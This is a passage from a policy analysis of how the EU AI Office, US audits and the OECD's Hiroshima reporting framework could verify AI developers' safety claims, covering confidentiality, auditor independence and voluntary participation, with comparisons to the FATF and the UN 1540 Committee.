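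These powers are new, and the Commission may not yet have the means to use them fully. In spring 2026 it still depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered access to a model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September the Commission was working on its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on companies' statements alone (etailment, *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise). Forty people at the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

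### Audits in the United States

American audits are further off or voluntary. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so nobody can yet judge how thorough they will be. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they may see and whether they can publish a bad result.

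### What an international body would receive

The OECD would receive almost none of these results automatically. A company that commissions a review decides whether to share it. The White House accord and the Illinois audits are meant for an American audience, and the OECD would have to rely on whatever became public.

The EU evidence would be the most useful but is the hardest to obtain. The confidentiality rule reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. The OECD is not a country's regulator, so the rule does not cover it. The Commission could still publish a finding that a company had supplied misleading information. The OECD could then compare that finding with the company's Hiroshima report and might have evidence strong enough to justify delisting,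 which it usually lacks.

In the meantime, it would help if reports showed which parts an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. Bogen and colleagues recommend this, having found most Hiroshima answers hard to verify. The OECD could add these four items as short fields beside each answer without auditing anything itself.

### Confidentiality and independence

Companies have reason to worry about giving outsiders access. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon's cloud business noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. An auditor who leaked a developer's model weights could do more harm than the audit prevented.

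However, this argument is mainly about who sees which information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for blurring the difference between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to an authority that must protect it. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed sharing the details of how developers train their models only with governments, and sharing evidence about risks and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. For the weapons-testing claim, an auditor could read the test records in a locked room and tell the OECD only whether each released model had a test record, which would give an attacker no useful information.

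Auditor independence is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear their managers or own shares that would lose value after a bad result. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it considers whether they share ownership, staff or resources with AI providers, and whether they have had contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. The test is sensible, but many of the people who understand the most advanced models have recently worked for the companies that build them. Letting a public body choose the auditor and charge the company would remove the worst incentive, which is to be lenient in order to be rehired, without shrinking the pool of experts.

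### Participation and sovereignty

The Hiroshima framework is voluntary, so companies could respond to compulsory audits by no longer reporting. The FATF can be demanding because a country that refuses to cooperate may lose foreign investment, while a company that leaves the OECD's list loses only a logo on a web page. If the OECD required audits of every answer, it would probably lose most of its small reporters, who could not afford them, and perhaps some large ones.

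An optional audit would avoid most of this. Small firms could keep reporting as they do now, while a developer that wanted more credit could pay for a review and show the result. Companies with something to hide would not volunteer, but governments could partly correct this by requiring audited answers from developers that bid for large public contracts.

In the 1540 Committee, the objection to ratings like the FATF's is that they would intrude on sovereignty. They would contradict the assurance that the Committee's matrix does not measure compliance, and governments that already resented being told which laws to pass might stop sending information. The Committee also decides by consensus, so any member could block a bad rating for itself or an ally.

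Still, most of these governments already let FATF-style evaluators examine how they stop money from reaching weapons programmes, so they do not reject outside examination in principle. Examination is easier when governments consent to it, as Croatia and Poland did when they reviewed each other's 1540 controls in 2013, and the Committee could encourage many more such reviews. Two friendly governments may be lenient with each other, and a government that secretly helped a terrorist group would never volunteer. But prosecutors from a neighbouring country could find a law that does not work, and the government under review might fix it without the Committee having to call it a breach.
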